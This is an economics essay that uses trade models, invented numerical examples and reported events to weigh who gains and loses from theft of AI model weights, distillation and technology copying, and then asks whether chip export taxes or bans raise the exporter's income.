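The victim's gain probably depends most on the assumption that its workers can change industries. Ruffin and Jones say that the gain requires this. In their example, if all 100 home workers had to stay in chips after the theft, they would have to sell at the thief's price, a quarter of a unit of clothing per chip. Home real income would fall from 54.8 to 25, half of what the country would have with no trade. Each worker who leaves chips adds 0.75 to that total, so the country gains only if at least about 40% of them leave. Even then, those who stay lose more than half their real income. Chip designers are unlikely to be as productive in their second-best job as in their first, which makes a loss for the country more likely, at least for some years.

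The result also depends on competitive pricing, which means that the home country earns no rent it could lose and that the thief sells at cost. If either condition fails, the theft is worse for the home country. If the home country's chipmakers had acted together and charged the foreign country the most it would pay, they would have sold 40 chips for 60 units of clothing, and home income before the theft would have been 60 instead of 54.8. A thief with market power could also keep much of the saving. In this example the home country still gains if the thief charges three times its cost, but a country closer to the break-even point would start to lose at a lower markup.

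Ruffin and Jones also set aside the effect of theft on the incentive to invent. Lai (2008), in *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox*, found that this effect can push towards a gain or a loss, depending on how much copying there already is, even though companies that expect to be copied would seem to have less reason to do research. In his model, companies in the rich North invent new products and sell them above cost until companies in the poorer South copy them. Copying a product takes labour, and copying it faster takes more. As the South's labour force grows, it copies more. At first this raises both the rate of invention and Northern wages relative to Southern ones, so the North gains. Once the Southern labour force is large enough, further growth raises Southern wages relative to Northern ones, and the North eventually loses. In an earlier model by Paul Krugman,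 which Lai contrasts with his own, the rate of invention is fixed and more copying always raises the South's relative wage.

The last assumption is that the two countries never fight and neither minds if the other gets ahead. In Ruffin and Jones's example, the countries start with equal total income, and after the theft the thief has 20% more. They acknowledge that a country might feel worse off for falling behind, even if it could buy more than before.

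*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that countries stay at peace. In its model, two countries that do not trade each divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. If a conflict breaks out, they split their combined output in proportion to their weapons. Better technology makes a country more productive at making both weapons and consumer goods. A transfer of technology from the leading country therefore increases the total output it could win a share of, but also gives it a better-armed rival.

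The leader loses if the follower is far behind and conflict is likely. A follower that is far enough behind puts all its resources into weapons, so better technology only gives it more weapons. This happens when its productivity is below a third of the leader's if conflict is certain, or below a seventh if the odds of conflict are even. Above these thresholds, the follower also makes consumer goods, and the leader gains from further improvement. The leader is therefore worst off when the follower has caught up partway, as in Samuelson's example, though for a different reason. The equations of Camacho and colleagues imply that when conflict is certain, a transfer that brings the follower level with the leader hurts the leader only if the follower started at less than an eighth of the leader's productivity.

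## What would a thief of model weights gain, and what would the owner lose?

A thief would gain the use of one very good model, but only on the chips it has or can get, and only until its own models or free ones catch up. The owner would lose customers and charge lower prices, but part of its loss would be a gain for users in its own country.

### How weights differ from a blueprint

In the examples of Samuelson and of Ruffin and Jones, a technology is like a blueprint that every worker can follow at once. After the foreign country steals the chip technology, any of its 480 workers can use it at full productivity indefinitely.

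Real blueprints are less useful than this. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Commission that stolen blueprints have helped China, but that stealing the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems helps more. Lohn's example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. It is hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that is mainly in its engineers' heads.

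Stolen weights work immediately for anyone who loads them onto suitable chips, but they contain little of the skill that went into making them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes weights as the end product of the developer's entire investment and warns that a thief could bypass the research behind them. This is true for the stolen model, but the file doesn't include the training data, the training code or the lessons of failed experiments, so a thief who wants a better model next year still has to work out how to build one. Training the stolen model further gives the thief a better start than it would otherwise have had, but that also requires chips.

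The training method is therefore the closest match to a stolen technology in the trade models, and developers guard it separately. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In at least one criminal case of this kind, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lohn expects more of this knowledge to be exposed to theft because companies are digitizing it for AI agents to use.

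Weights also go out of date. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which looks too high at present. A stolen model can help the thief catch up with the owner but not overtake it, so a theft can erase only the lead the owner already has. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months.

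### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country's monthly AI output equals its model's quality times the number of chips running it. The owner has a model of quality 1 and 75 chips, so it produces 75 units. The rival has a model of quality 0.8 and 15 chips, so it produces 12. The table shows what the rival gains by stealing the owner's model if it has 15 chips and if it has 45.

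| Rival's chips | Output with its own model | Output with the stolen model | Gain from theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| 45 | 36 | 45 | 9 |

After the theft, the rival has the same model as the owner but, with 15 chips, still produces only a fifth as much. Chips matter much more than the model here. Without a theft, 30 more chips would add 24 units to the rival's output, eight times what the theft adds. The stolen model is worth as much to the rival as 3.75 extra chips.

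The gain also shrinks over time. Suppose that without the theft, the rival would have improved its own model steadily from 0.8 to 1 over eight months, which is within Amodei's range. The theft is then worth 3 units a month at first and nothing by the end, for a total of 12 units, or one month of the rival's output before the theft.

So far, all of the rival's chips run models. But a developer also needs chips for training, and theft can free those. Suppose the rival has ten more chips, used only for the training that would have raised its model's quality over the eight months. Once it has the stolen model, it no longer needs to catch up, so it can use all 25 chips to run the model and produce 25 units a month. Over eight months it produces 200 units, compared with 108 if it had stolen nothing, so the gain is now 92 units instead of 12. The rival ends the period with a model as good as the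 one it would have trained itself, but it has lost eight months of practice at training and will have to keep stealing if it never goes back to training.

The rival could instead keep the ten chips on training and try to build a better model than the stolen one. It would have less output now but might take the lead later. In both cases, most of the thief's gain probably comes from not having to train the stolen model. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the cost of training the most powerful models in the billions of dollars, including computing infrastructure and specialist staff.

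The example may overstate the thief's gain, because the best models are often expensive to run. If the stolen model needed 50% more chips for each answer than the rival's own, the rival's 15 chips would produce only 10 units, fewer than the 12 they produced before. At 25% more, output would stay at 12. This matters for China, because some users see Chinese models as more efficient and affordable than American ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A thief could avoid the problem by making a smaller model from the stolen one. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the major AI companies routinely do this with their own models, and that Google's Gemini Flash series is one result.

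In another respect, the example understates the gain. Multiplying quality by chips assumes that enough output from a weaker model can replace the output of a stronger one. That is reasonable for translating documents or answering customers, but not for tasks the weaker model can't do at all, such as finding a software flaw that only the best models can find. Some of these tasks need few chips, so a shortage of chips would not stop a thief from doing them. Lohn thinks China had limited incentive to steal weights until recently, and that this is changing because the leading models now give an advantage in hacking.

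### Do chip controls make theft more or less attractive?

Stolen weights are worth little to a rival that can't run them at scale, and a chip control that slows the rival's training also limits how many users it can serve. In the example, holding the rival to 15 chips instead of 45 reduces the value of the stolen model from 9 units a month to 3. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, adds that the search for better training methods also takes many chips.

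But the table holds the quality of the rival's own model fixed, and a rival with more chips would probably have a better model. Suppose it could reach a quality of 0.95 with 45 chips but only 0.8 with 15. Theft would then add 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 units without the control and 0.2 × 15 = 3 units with it, so the control would make theft more attractive. In general, the gain from theft is the number of chips multiplied by the quality gap between the stolen model and the rival's own. A control that cuts the rival's chips to a third raises that gain if it more than triples the quality gap.

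The two gains are equal in percentage terms, since going from 12 units to 15 and going from 36 to 45 are both rises of 25%. If the first uses of AI are the most valuable, a rival with few chips may gain as much from 3 extra units as a rival with many chips gains from 9. The chips a thief saves on training are also worth more to it when it can't buy others.

Refusing to sell access to a model also gives rivals more reason to steal it. Lohn points out that Anthropic did not make its Mythos model available for outsiders to test, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A rival that can rent a model may still want to steal a copy that the owner can't switch off.

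Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, gives some evidence that scarce chips encourage copying. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation uses computing power much more efficiently than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow and partly evade the chip bans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with these companies, but the argument is plausible.

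China also has reasons not to steal model weights. Lohn describes its incentives as mixed, because Chinese companies want to reach as many users as possible with cheap, good-enough models, whereas American companies are racing to build the most capable ones. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and in April 2026 the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the chips that the US had recently agreed to sell it. Lohn suggests that the government fears depending on foreign technology and worries that a model might carry its designers' worldview or hidden triggers. Stealing a model would remove the worry about dependence, but the stolen model might still carry that worldview or those triggers.

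Chip controls probably reduce how much a thief could do with stolen weights, at least in uses that need many chips. But they also make theft more attractive relative to the rival's lawful alternatives, so a government that restricts chips has more reason to care about the security of its developers' weights.

### The owner's lost rents

The owner's loss depends on whether the thief, or someone the thief supplies, competes with the owner for sales. American developers already block their services in China, so they lose no existing sales when Chinese users switch to a stolen model. They could lose sales in the United States and in third countries, and losses in these two markets affect American income differently.

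Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American developer sells AI service at $10 a unit. Each unit uses $4 of chip time. Once it has paid for training, the developer would be willing to sell a unit for as little as $4, so the other $6 is rent. It sells 60 units in the United States and 40 in third countries. A thief then starts selling service from the stolen model in the third countries. The thief has fewer and less efficient chips, so it can supply only 10 units, at a cost of $6 each. Suppose this lowers the price to $7 everywhere.

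| Who gains or loses | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Owner, on its 60 American sales | −$180 |
| Owner, on the 30 foreign sales it keeps | −$90 |
| Owner, on the 10 foreign sales it loses | −$60 |
| American users | +$180 |
| **United States in total** | **−$150** |
| Users in third countries | +$120 |
| Thief | +$10 |

The owner loses $330. American users gain the $180 that the owner loses on American sales, so the United States loses only the remaining $150, which the owner loses on sales in third countries. The thief gains very little from selling the service. The world loses $20 because the thief spends $2 more on each of its 10 units than the owner would have.

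This calculation leaves out any extra use of AI at the lower price. If Americans bought 20 more units, the owner would earn another $60 on them and the buyers would gain about $30, which would cut the national loss to $60. With about 33 more units, the United States would break even. That is a large increase on 60 units, but demand for AI has been growing much faster. It is harder to say whether the owner could get the extra chips at the same cost.

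The loss would be much larger if the thief published the weights. Anyone with chips could then run the model, and competition might push the price down to the $4 the chip time costs. The owner would then lose all $600 of its rent. American users would get $360 of it and foreign users $240, so the United States would lose $240 before counting any extra use. Limiting the thief's chips would not prevent this, since data centres in other countries would run the model. Prices might not fall that far, though, because large companies would probably refuse to run a model they knew was stolen, for fear of lawsuits.

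Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the real amounts. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of that came from the United States, which leaves more than $1.5 billion from abroad. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. If the US share stayed the same, more than $5 billion of that came from abroad.

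Only part of this revenue is rent. Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense, and the company made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026, so over its lifetime it has not yet earned more than its costs. It stands to lose the margin on each sale over the cost of serving it, and it needs that margin to pay for training. If customers left, the company could use their share of its chips for other customers or for research. It could not easily give the chips up, because many of its contracts, which total more than $500 billion, require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

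American cloud companies would also lose some of the fees they earn from selling AI models. In 2025, Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google and paid them about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents for each dollar of those sales. But if a customer switched to a cheaper model running in Amazon's data centres, Amazon would still earn money from the chips.

The gains to users would spread more widely than the owner's losses. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States in September 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But Anthropic earned most of its money in the United States, where it presumably has more large business customers. Lower prices would therefore help many people in countries such as South Korea and Australia who pay Anthropic little or nothing today.

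### Free models leave less to steal

Users of free Chinese models pay only for chip time, which limits what an American developer can charge. That limit also caps how much the developer could lose from a theft and how much users could gain from it.

In the example, suppose a free model has a quality of 0.8. Chip time that costs $4 produces one unit on the owner's model and 0.8 of a unit on the free one, so a unit costs $5 on the free model. If customers see the two as interchangeable apart from quality, the owner can charge at most $5, and its rent is $1 a unit instead of $6. If a thief then published the better model and the price fell to $4, the owner would lose only $100. American users would get $60 of that, and the United States would be $40 poorer. Users would gain less from the theft than they would without the free model, because it had already given them most of the benefit.

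The thief also gains less. If the best free model improves to 0.95, a rival with 15 chips gains 0.75 units a month by stealing the owner's model, down from 3.

Real customers don't seem to treat the models as so interchangeable. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its revenue in all of 2025, even though free Chinese models were widely available. Anthropic also says that businesses have been slower to adopt open-weight models than the leading closed ones. But Lohn told the commission that free Chinese models undercut the market for American AI services, and that even major US companies use them because the models can run on the companies' own servers. The Republican committee chairs investigating the delivery company DoorDash over its use of Chinese models accepted that these can offer lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China,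 *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). So free models have probably taken some of the rent that a thief could threaten, though clearly not most of it.

This may not last. Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. If they do, American developers will be able to charge more and have more to lose from a theft.

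### Known thefts and security ratings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had happened, because neither a thief nor an embarrassed company would have much reason to disclose one.

The evidence that the weights are vulnerable is better. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for AI developers, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. A company at level 3 can withstand conventional attacks but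 not espionage by technically advanced states, according to ProtoThema.

Anthropic's August risk report also acknowledged that the company's security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). When Representative Ro Khanna asked at a congressional hearing whether distillation was the most significant threat, Yusuf Mahmood, a witness from the America First Policy Institute, answered that the United States could not protect its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

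Developers spend time and money guarding against theft even if no one steals anything. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better and partly to work on the model's behaviour. It also assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a developer that delays training to improve security may lose some of its lead.

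### Alleged distillation

Distillation has drawn many public accusations, unlike theft of weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model.

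On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They said those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The targets included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

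China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. A ministry spokesperson accused the United States of using its security agencies to intervene in ordinary commercial activity, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

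The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Toner told the Senate that academics often use it in research on the major companies' models. But that does not answer the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get access that the American companies had refused them. Lohn finds it unclear whether any of the American laws on computer fraud, digital copyright and economic espionage prohibit such distillation. American developers are in an awkward position to complain, since authors and publishers accuse them of taking work without permission to train their models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books.

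Unlike a theft of weights, distillation earns the American companies some money. The advisory accuses the Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk, so they paid for at least some of the answers, though not for the right to train a competing model on them.

It is hard to estimate from a count of exchanges how much distillation improved Chinese models, or how many sales American companies lost as a result. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that developers who rely on distillation should have little confidence in the models they produce.

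Suppose the rival's model in the example would have a quality of only 0.7 without distillation. On 15 chips, distillation is then worth 1.5 units a month, and stealing the weights would add another 3. If American companies stopped distillation without securing their weights, a theft would be worth 4.5 units a month instead of 3, so the rival would have more reason to attempt one.

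## Does theft lower income in the long run by discouraging innovation?

Theft can lower income in the long run, because a company that expects rivals to copy its next product has less reason to develop it. But copying also frees workers for research, and economists disagree about which effect is larger. So far, copying has probably done little to discourage innovation in American AI, mainly because the suspected copiers sell little in the markets where American developers earn their money.

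The examples of Samuelson and of Ruffin and Jones cover a single period, so they leave out any effect on invention. Over a longer period, even a small effect matters. If a theft raised a country's income by 1% but slowed its growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, after about ten years the country would be poorer than if the theft had not happened.

Suppose a new product would earn its inventor $20 million a year and investors want a 5% return. If no one copies the product, it is worth $400 million. If there is a 20% chance each year that a rival copies it and wipes out the profit, investors need a 25% return to cover the risk, and the product is worth only $80 million. The risk of copying would therefore lead the inventor to drop the product if developing it costs between $80 million and $400 million.

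### Krugman's model of copying

*A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman 1979) contains the first formal model of continual invention and copying. A rich region, the North, invents products, and a poorer one, the South, learns to make them. The total number of products grows at rate i. Each year the South copies a fraction t of the products that only the North can make. Southern wages are lower, so production of a copied product moves south.

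In the long run the South's list of products must grow as fast as the total, which happens when the North has i/t exclusive products for every product the South can make. If Ls and Ln are the Southern and Northern labour forces, then:

**Northern wage ÷ Southern wage = ((i/t) × (Ls/Ln))^(1 − θ)**

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily buyers substitute one product for another. Faster copying leaves the North with fewer exclusive products, so its workers must make and sell more of each one, which lowers its price. If i = t, θ = 0.5, and the South has four times as many workers, Northern workers earn twice as much as Southern ones. If t doubles, they earn 1.41 times as much.

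Real income need not fall when the relative wage does. The table shows a Northern worker's real wage at different copying rates, with the other numbers unchanged and the real wage without copying set to 100.

| Copying rate ÷ innovation rate | Northern wage ÷ Southern wage | Northern real wage | Southern real wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 148 | 23 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 161 | 57 |
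| 1 | 2.00 | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 128 | 90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |

The North's relative wage falls with each row of the table, but its real wage rises at first. When the South can make only a few products, each additional one gives Northern buyers another cheap good. Further down the table, rising Southern wages make everything the North already imports more expensive, which outweighs this gain. Doubling the copying rate from 1 to 2 cuts the North's relative wage by 29% but its real wage by only 15%.

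The model can't show whether copying discourages invention, because it fixes the rate of innovation. In the model, inventing is free and inventors earn no profit that a copier could take.

### When companies decide how much to invent

In *Endogenous Product Cycles*, Grossman and Helpman (1989) assume that inventing and copying both require labour, so companies do either only if they expect to profit. Faster copying ends Northern inventors' profits sooner, but it also makes those profits larger while they last, because workers who used to make the copied products now make the remaining ones. In this model the second effect is stronger, so faster copying leads to more innovation.

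With i and t as before, the North's long-run rate of innovation satisfies:

**((1 − θ)/θ) × (h − i) × (i + t)/i = ρ + i + t**

The left side is the annual profit on a product as a share of the cost of inventing one, where h is how fast the number of products would grow if every Northern worker did research. The right side is the return that investors require, which includes their impatience, ρ, and the risk that the product is copied, t. It also includes i, because each invention makes the next one cheaper, which lowers the value of existing products.

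Suppose θ is 0.5, h is 11% and ρ is 3%. Without copying, the number of products grows by 4% a year and investors require a return of 7%. If the South copies 10% of the North's exclusive products each year, the required return rises to 18%. Companies can earn that much because the North now makes only a third of all products and sells much more of each. The number of products therefore grows faster, by 5% a year.

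This result depends on Northern workers moving easily from copied products to new ones, and on new products selling alongside old ones. The gain from theft in Ruffin and Jones's example depended on a similar ease of movement. If research improves existing products instead, copying can slow innovation. AI seems closer to that case, since a developer's new model largely replaces its previous one.

### Helpman and Taylor on protecting inventions

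Helpman (1993), in *Innovation, Imitation, and Intellectual Property Rights*, used a similar model to study what happens if the South protects Northern inventions more strictly. He assumed that Southern policy sets the copying rate. He split the effect on welfare into four parts: the terms of trade, where goods are made, how many products are available, and how people spread their consumption over time.

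Stricter protection raises innovation at first, because inventors expect to keep their profits for longer. In the long run it lowers innovation, because more production stays in the North and employs workers who could have done research. In the example above, cutting the copying rate from 10% to 5% would eventually reduce innovation from 5% to about 4.8%.

In Helpman's model, the South always loses from stricter protection. The North gains from better terms of trade but still loses overall if copying was already slow. A country whose inventions are rarely copied could therefore gain from somewhat more copying, as in the upper rows of the table.

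Taylor (1994), in *Trips, Trade, and Growth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about innovation. In his model, both countries do research, which lowers the cost of making existing goods. He found that the world does less research and probably grows more slowly when each country protects only inventions made at home by its own companies than when each protects all inventions.

To see why, suppose that an improvement in clothing production takes 100 American researchers or 150 Chinese ones to develop, and that the factories are in China. If China protects foreign inventions, the Americans do the research and sell the result to the factories. If it doesn't, only Chinese companies can profit from the improvement, so the research takes 150 people instead of 100, and less of it is worth doing.

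The country that used to export its research loses because its wages fall relative to the other country's and its growth slows. The other country does more research than before and its relative wage rises, but all of its industries improve more slowly, so it may lose as well.

The two models reach different conclusions largely because they describe different harms. In Taylor's model no one copies anything, but the threat of copying stops companies from doing research for the other market, so Northern workers never benefit from production moving somewhere cheaper. In Helpman's model only the North can invent, so weak protection can't push research to a less efficient place.

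Neither model includes companies that pay to move their own production abroad. Jakobsson and Segerstrom (2012), in *In Support of the TRIPs Agreement*, added such companies to a model of invention and costly copying. TRIPs is the 1994 agreement that required members of the World Trade Organization to protect intellectual property. Jakobsson and Segerstrom represented the agreement by making copying about four times as hard. Southern companies then copied 5% of the products made in foreign-owned factories each year, down from 25%.

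With trade costs held fixed, long-run real income rose by 10% in the South and 4% in the North. Northern companies moved production south faster because they faced less risk of being copied, and this freed Northern workers for research. Innovation increased only temporarily, but it permanently raised the number of products in the world. The North's wage fell from 2.34 to 2.18 times the South's, even though the North's real income rose.

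So the benefit that Helpman attributed to copying came instead from companies moving their own factories. But the size of the gain is doubtful, because Jakobsson and Segerstrom chose how much harder copying became so that their model would match the rise in foreign investment in developing countries between 1990 and 2005. They therefore credit stronger protection with most of an investment boom that could have had other causes.

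### Copying can change what companies invent

A company that earns nothing from a market has no reason to design products for it. Grinols and Lin (1997), in *Asymmetric Intellectual Property Rights Protection and North-South Welfare*, give the example of drugs for tropical diseases. In their model, if the South stops protecting Northern inventions, the North stops inventing products for Southern buyers. The South gets cheaper copies of existing products but no new ones. The North loses Southern sales but may still gain overall, because researchers who worked on Southern products can now work on Northern ones or make consumer goods.

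Copying can similarly affect the design of production methods. *Endogenous Process Innovation under Piracy and Multinational Enterprise* (Christian 1994) models an inventor who chooses whether a new method should save mainly labour or mainly capital. If the inventor earns money from using the method in a country short of capital, it tries to save capital. If that country copies the method without paying, the inventor designs it for conditions at home. By the same logic, an American AI developer that earns nothing in China has little reason to design models for a country short of chips, although it may want to save chips for its own benefit.

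Christian also shows that the copying country's welfare and the inventor's profits could both be higher than under piracy if the country respected the inventor's rights in return for a payment from the inventor. Each side would have to trust the other to keep the bargain, which the United States and China would find hard in AI.

### Evidence from patents, espionage and forced transfer

Park (2011), in *North–South models of intellectual property rights*, tested whether weak protection in poorer countries reduces research in rich ones. He used data on American multinationals and their affiliates in other developed countries, and weighted each foreign country's patent protection by its share of the market. According to a survey by Maxwell and Riker (2014), *The Economic Implications of Strengthening Intellectual Property Rights in Developing Countries*, stronger protection in developing countries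 had no significant positive effect on the companies' research spending. Their spending was strongly linked to protection in other developed countries. Across foreign countries, a 1% increase in the strength of patent rights was associated with about 0.9% more research spending.

This is probably because most of the companies sold mainly to other rich countries, so copying elsewhere cost them little. The result is therefore less reassuring about China today, which is a far larger market for many products than developing countries were then. Patent law is also only a rough measure of theft, since a country can have strict patent laws and still steal technology through espionage.

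Protection seems to matter more for where companies do research. Maxwell and Riker describe a study by Branstetter, Fisman and Foley of 16 countries that strengthened their intellectual property laws. Research spending by American companies' local affiliates rose by 23% in industries that rely heavily on patents. Some of this spending may have gone to adapting existing technology to the local market, so the increase doesn't show that the parent companies invented more.

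The best evidence on spying is about what the thief gains. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) matched reports from East German informants between 1970 and 1989 to the productivity gap between West and East German industries. The gap narrowed more in industries that the informants sent more information about. They estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the espionage. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information.

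East Germany remained far behind, so two decades of theft did not make up for the lack of a working economy. The study doesn't measure whether the theft led West German companies to do less research, but there is little reason to expect that it did, because East Germany was a small competitor in Western markets.

China has also obtained technology by requiring foreign companies to share it in return for access to its market. Unlike victims of theft, these companies can refuse, and they are compensated if they agree. Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, studied the policy with a model of several economies, using Chinese patents and data on foreign investment in China. They found that it had a significant effect on innovation and welfare around the world. Such a policy reduces what a multinational can earn from a new technology, even if the company does better by accepting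 the deal than by staying out of China. However, they estimated the size of the effect with the model, not by directly comparing companies that did and did not hand over technology.

### Has copying reduced investment in AI?

Investment in AI has kept growing despite widespread copying. Anthropic has contracts that total more than $500 billion, many of them for computing power, although it accuses Chinese companies of distilling its models. Copying has not made investment collapse, but it may have reduced it, since Anthropic might have committed more if it had felt safe from copying. Demand for AI has grown so quickly that only a very large reduction would be noticeable.

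Theft may have only a small effect on innovation. Park's results suggest that copying discourages research mainly when it threatens sales in the markets that fund the research. American developers have no sales in China to lose, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue in the United States.

AI models also lose much of their value quickly, even if no one copies them. In Taylor's model, every inventor eventually loses its profits to someone with a better invention, and investors allow for this. If the product that earns $20 million a year typically lasts about a year before a better one replaces it, investors need a return of about 105% a year. Adding a 20% annual risk of copying raises this to 125%, which cuts the product's value by 16%, compared with 80% for the long-lived product.

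Faster copying would be much more damaging. If the developer expected copiers to take its profits within about a month of each release, the product would lose more than 90% of its value. Distillation has not had this effect, since customers still pay for the original models. A thief who published the weights of each new model soon after its release might come closer to having it.

Copying can also change what developers spend money on before it changes how much they spend, as when Anthropic moved staff to security work. Developers may keep their best models to themselves or limit who can use them, which protects the incentive to invent but delays the benefits to users.

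## Can restricting chip exports raise the exporting country's income?

A country that supplies most of a product can raise its income by selling less of it abroad at a higher price, as long as it doesn't cut sales too far and its customers don't retaliate. The gain comes from charging foreigners more than the product costs to make, which Nvidia already does. A ban on Nvidia's sales to China therefore lowers US income, unless chips are so scarce that other customers would buy the chips China can't at about the same price.

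### The optimal export tax

In a simple example, a chip costs $20 to make and foreign demand is p = 100 − q, where p is the price in dollars and q is the number of chips sold. If many American companies compete to make the chip, the price falls to $20, so foreigners buy 80 chips and the United States earns no rent.

If the government taxes each exported chip by $40, the price rises to $60, foreigners buy 40 chips, and the Treasury collects $1,600. The companies still cover their costs on every chip they sell, so the country is $1,600 richer. Foreign buyers lose $2,400, because they pay more for 40 chips and go without the other 40.

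| Tax per chip | Price abroad | Chips exported | Gain to the exporting country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $20 | 80 | $0 |
| $20 | $40 | 60 | $1,200 |
| $40 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| $60 | $80 | 20 | $1,200 |
| $80 (same as a ban) | $100 | 0 | $0 |

The first dollar of tax raises $79 and costs the country almost nothing, because the country earned no rent on the one sale it loses. Raising the tax from $40 to $41 brings in $39 more on the chips still sold but loses the $40 of tax collected on one chip. *The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) explains import tariffs in the same way. A small tariff benefits a country large enough to move world prices, but a large one can make it poorer.

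The best export tax, as a share of the price foreigners pay, is 1 divided by the elasticity of foreign demand. This elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. At a price of $60, a 1% rise is 60 cents and reduces sales by 0.6 of a chip, or 1.5% of the 40 sold, so the best tax is 1/1.5, or two-thirds of the price. The tax should be higher when buyers find it harder to do without the product.

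Competing sellers can't get this gain by themselves, because each one ignores the effect of its sales on the price the others receive. *Is there a case for an optimal export tax on perennial crops?* makes this point about farmers, who plant more than would be best for their country.

For trade in general, Lashkaripour and Lugovskyy (2020) estimate relatively small gains from improving the terms of trade. The gains could be larger for a product with one dominant supplier. However, *Optimal Trade Policies and Market Power in General Equilibrium Trade Models* points out that the simple formula treats the exporting country as one seller facing one foreign market. A tax on chips sold to China is less effective if Chinese companies can rent untaxed chips in Malaysia, as they could until November 2026.

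### When the seller already charges more than cost

If a single company makes the chip, it charges $60 even without a tax, sells 40 chips and earns the $1,600 itself. Any restriction the government adds then reduces the country's income.

| Policy | Company's rent | Treasury | Exporting country's total | Foreign buyers' gain from the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | $1,600 | $0 | $1,600 | $800 |
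| 25% levy on revenue | $1,008 | $581 | $1,589 | $672 |
| Tax of $40 a chip | $400 | $800 | $1,200 | $200 |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nvidia is much closer to this case than to the competitive one. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), compared with 67% for the company in the example. Nvidia needs part of its margin to pay for research, but it has already paid to design the chips it sells now, so most of the margin on an extra sale is rent.

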